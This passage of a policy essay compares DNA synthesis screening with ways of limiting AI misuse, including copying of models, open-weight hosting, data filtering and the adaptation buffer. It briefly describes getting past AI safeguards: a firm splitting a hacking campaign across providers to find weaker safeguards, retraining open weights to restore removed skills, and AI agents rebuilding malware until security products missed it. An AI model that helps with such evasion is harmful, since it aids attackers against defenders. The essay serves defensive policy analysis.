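DNA screening has a milder version of this problem when someone uses AI to design a dangerous protein that isn't on any list. Developers fixed most of that weakness with a software update, because the new proteins still resembled known ones in ways software could detect. Useful training answers share no such feature, so no list of dangerous requests could stop a copier from collecting them.

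### Splitting the work among suppliers

An attacker could order a dangerous gene in short pieces from several companies and join them. But the pieces have to make up one particular sequence, so anyone who compared the orders could see that they fit together. George Church's 2004 proposal included a clearinghouse to make that comparison.

A copier's exchanges with a model don't have to fit together. If a provider blocks 10,000 questions, the copier can ask 10,000 different ones, or ask another model, and its own model may learn about as much. For example, Zhipu split a campaign between two American companies. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had the other company's best model solve hacking exercises and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Zhipu's employees chose these models after failing with Fable, because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

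Each company's own records would show only part of such a project. Comparing records could help, as the American agencies recommend, but AI companies would have to look for the same people, payment cards or networks behind different accounts, rather than matching pieces as DNA companies do.

### What the customer keeps

DNA can be copied almost as easily as software. A laboratory can grow more of a gene in bacteria for very little money, and a working virus makes its own copies. The more important difference is that copying a gene only produces the same gene, while a model trained on answers collected from another model can handle tasks that nobody gave the original. A customer who wants a different gene usually has to place another order, which gives a company another chance to refuse, but the owner of the imitation model no longer needs the original's provider.

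Benchtop synthesisers are the closest match to open-weight models, because both let users produce things without going through the supplier. Under the new American policy, a new machine will need authorisation from a screening service before each job. A developer could build a similar check into an open-weight model's software, but anyone who has the weights can run them without it. The owner of a benchtop machine might disable its check too, but would need to understand the hardware and would still need to buy chemicals for every run.

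The policy exempts existing machines, much as a new rule for AI would not cover weights that people have already downloaded. But synthesisers eventually wear out, whereas people can keep using an old model indefinitely and improve it with fine-tuning or better tools.

### What an attacker still needs

Someone who has dangerous DNA still needs equipment, materials and practical skill to make a weapon. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that society can add checks at these later steps now, without strictly controlling AI development.

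Much computer crime has no such steps. Anthropic describes an attack in which criminals using Claude went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

For biology, the differences between DNA and AI mostly mean that the check belongs with the DNA company, which can refuse a dangerous order whether the buyer got the instructions from Claude, a copy of Claude or a textbook. The same differences make DNA screening a weaker guide to preventing hacking, because an attacker with a capable model may not need to buy anything else. The best remaining option is to protect the target, whose owner can fix weaknesses before an attacker uses them.

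### Why abilities spread even without copying

Pilz and colleagues give a reason to prepare for widely available models even if nobody copies frontier models. As cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the cost of an ability, the largest developers get it first, then medium-sized companies and finally individuals.

As an invented example, suppose an ability costs $100 million to develop and the cost falls by a factor of three every year. It will cost $1 million after about four years and $10,000 after about eight. If copying also cuts the cost fivefold, the ability reaches each of those costs about 18 months earlier. If the cost instead falls by a factor of ten every year, the same fivefold cut brings the dates forward by only about eight months.

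A fivefold saving is in line with Epoch AI's estimate for broad abilities, but the saving could be much larger for a single narrow skill, which may be all an attacker needs. Even so, a government that stopped all copying would only delay the spread of dangerous abilities.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two policy aims. One is to track the most advanced models, which will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. The other is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from people who would misuse it. Building a model with that ability costs less every year, so controlling the ability means watching more and more people.

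Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone else, instead of trying to control the ability forever. Governments can lengthen this buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier or by delaying their spread. Toner therefore supports some limits on access, but only to gain time.

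Suppose a developer restricts a new model to selected organisations for three months, and open-weight models match it six months after its general release. Defenders then have nine months to prepare. But the restriction adds those three months only if open-weight developers need access to the model to match it. If they reach the same ability through their own research, the restriction may not delay them.

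*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. The table applies these categories to biological attacks, with examples from Toner, and to attacks on infrastructure, with examples from Bernardi and colleagues.

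| Measure | Engineered virus | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | DNA screening | international agreements to trace and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | disease monitoring, protective equipment | AI tools that find and fix weaknesses |
| Remedy | rapid production of vaccines and treatments | backup power for hospitals, plans to restart the grid |

None of these measures requires knowing which model the attacker used or whether its developer copied another one.

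### DNA screening as a barrier to AI-assisted misuse

AI makes DNA screening more important because it may give novices knowledge they used to lack. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* describes how chatbots and specialised biological models could help novices use synthetic DNA to make dangerous pathogens. In the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, life scientists, AI developers and other experts ask legislators to require screening of DNA orders and of the equipment for making DNA. The signatories hold a wide range of views on AI policy, so people can support screening even if they disagree about restricting models.

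The barrier works only if it covers nearly every supplier, because an attacker needs just one that doesn't screen. Mehta and Hopkins recommend using government purchasing and international standards to bring in suppliers that the new American policy doesn't reach.

Screening also has to keep up with AI-designed sequences. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* describes current list-based screening as uneven and proposes a standard system that uses AI. It also recommends that the government test biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, for dangerous abilities.

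Christine Wormuth of NTI considers screening essential but wants other safeguards too, including managed access to biological AI tools. Managed access would give the tools' providers a chance to stop someone before they try to order DNA, but only if the person can't get an equally good tool elsewhere.

### Early access for software defenders

Software has no equivalent of a DNA company, but its owners can patch it. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, gave selected organisations time to repair flaws before models with similar skills became widely available. Pilz and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that leading developers could use their better models this way.

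Kapoor and Narayanan see an encouraging precedent in fuzzers, programs that look for flaws in software by feeding it large amounts of unusual input. Fuzzers have long tested software at a scale that people can't match. Anyone can download one, yet they became a standard tool for defenders, who have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do.

But Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing "important but insufficient". Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often lack the staff to protect themselves, even if a large software company has the best model. They also have to install software fixes, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show that a published fix can help an attacker who acts before users install it.

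### Duties for companies that host open-weight models

Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes of memory, which takes at least ten H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. Most users will therefore rent the chips or pay a company to run the model for them.

Large cloud companies could check customers and stop harmful uses much as the provider of a closed model does. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these companies verify their customers, monitor suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. Cloud companies can already cut off customers, as Amazon did when it stopped hosting the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

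A law could require companies that sell access to open-weight models to filter requests about hacking and biology and to keep records. A company that only rents out chips could do less, because its customers control the software and it may not see their requests. For such a company, the law would have to rely more on checks on its customers.

These duties would not reach smaller models. At half a byte per parameter, a student with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single high-end gaming card. Larger models may soon fit too, since Toner notes that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Host duties would therefore lengthen the buffer for the strongest open-weight models but not control them permanently.

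### Removing hacking from the training data

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before publishing its weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, as fears grew about more autonomous AI hacking. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

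| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot may have missed some of the relevant material, or the model may have learned most of its hacking skill from ordinary programming. If ordinary programming is the main source, removing dangerous subjects from training data will have the same weakness as blocking dangerous questions at an API.

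The cuts don't seem to have done much harm to ordinary coding. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Other developers should therefore be able to copy the measure without losing much coding performance. They would have to copy it for it to work, because an attacker can choose DeepSeek's model instead.

Moonshot's figures apply to the model as released, but anyone with the weights could train it on hacking material again. OpenAI tested this kind of misuse by fine-tuning its own gpt-oss models for harmful tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the models improved, especially in biology, but on average stayed below OpenAI's closed o3 model. A test like this is a better guide to the risk of an open release than a score for the unmodified model. OpenAI's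 researchers also expect that even small open models could eventually reach the level the company classifies as high risk, and they call for more investment in society's defences.

### When the buffer is too short

The United States took 25 years after the first synthetic virus to adopt a binding rule on gene synthesis, while open-weight AI models trail the leading ones by months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on the hacking test CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. After Kimi K3 was released the following July, Irregular found that K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from failed attempts much more reliably than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier. K3 still did not turn its research on software vulnerabilities into a confirmed breach.

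A few months may be enough to fix a browser, but not to pass a law or replace a hospital's old computers. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes existing models better at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from open models, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

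Governments can set up DNA screening, backup power and stocks of protective equipment before they know which ability will spread next, because these are useful whatever the next model can do. The buffer before an ability spreads matters more for measures that depend on that ability, such as fixing flaws that a new model has just found.

### Harms that favour the attacker

More time doesn't help if no good defence exists. Pilz and colleagues warn that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A leading developer also loses its advantage in a field where models have stopped improving, because other developers eventually reach the same level. It could still run more copies of its model than an attacker can, but that helps only if the model can find a defence.

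AI can also weaken defences that used to work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software, then rebuilt the software until the products no longer detected it. Defenders had relied on each new detection to slow attackers down and cost them money.

Pilz and colleagues therefore accept that governments may have to restrict some abilities if defence is impossible or too intrusive. Kapoor and Narayanan are more wary of restrictions. They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so restrictions meant to stop misuse would have to keep getting stricter, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat them. This is a good reason not to rely on restrictions alone, but a weaker objection to keeping one especially dangerous model from the public while defenders prepare.

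### Who pays for adaptation

DNA companies paid for voluntary screening and could include the cost in their prices. Adaptation to AI needs money from many organisations that don't sell AI, such as hospitals and water companies. It also competes for funding with efforts to control the technology itself. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, in which adaptation receives an estimated 27% of total finance and most of the rest goes towards cutting emissions.

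Kapoor and Narayanan think governments are drawn to restricting AI companies partly because it is easier than building better defences. A president can act alone against a few companies, but better defences need money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. They say bluntly that the American government has a poor record at this.

NIST's duties under the new DNA screening policy depend on available funding. CSIS wants lawmakers to give NIST and CAISI budgets that match their responsibilities. Without that money, the government could have a binding screening rule but too few people to check whether suppliers follow it.
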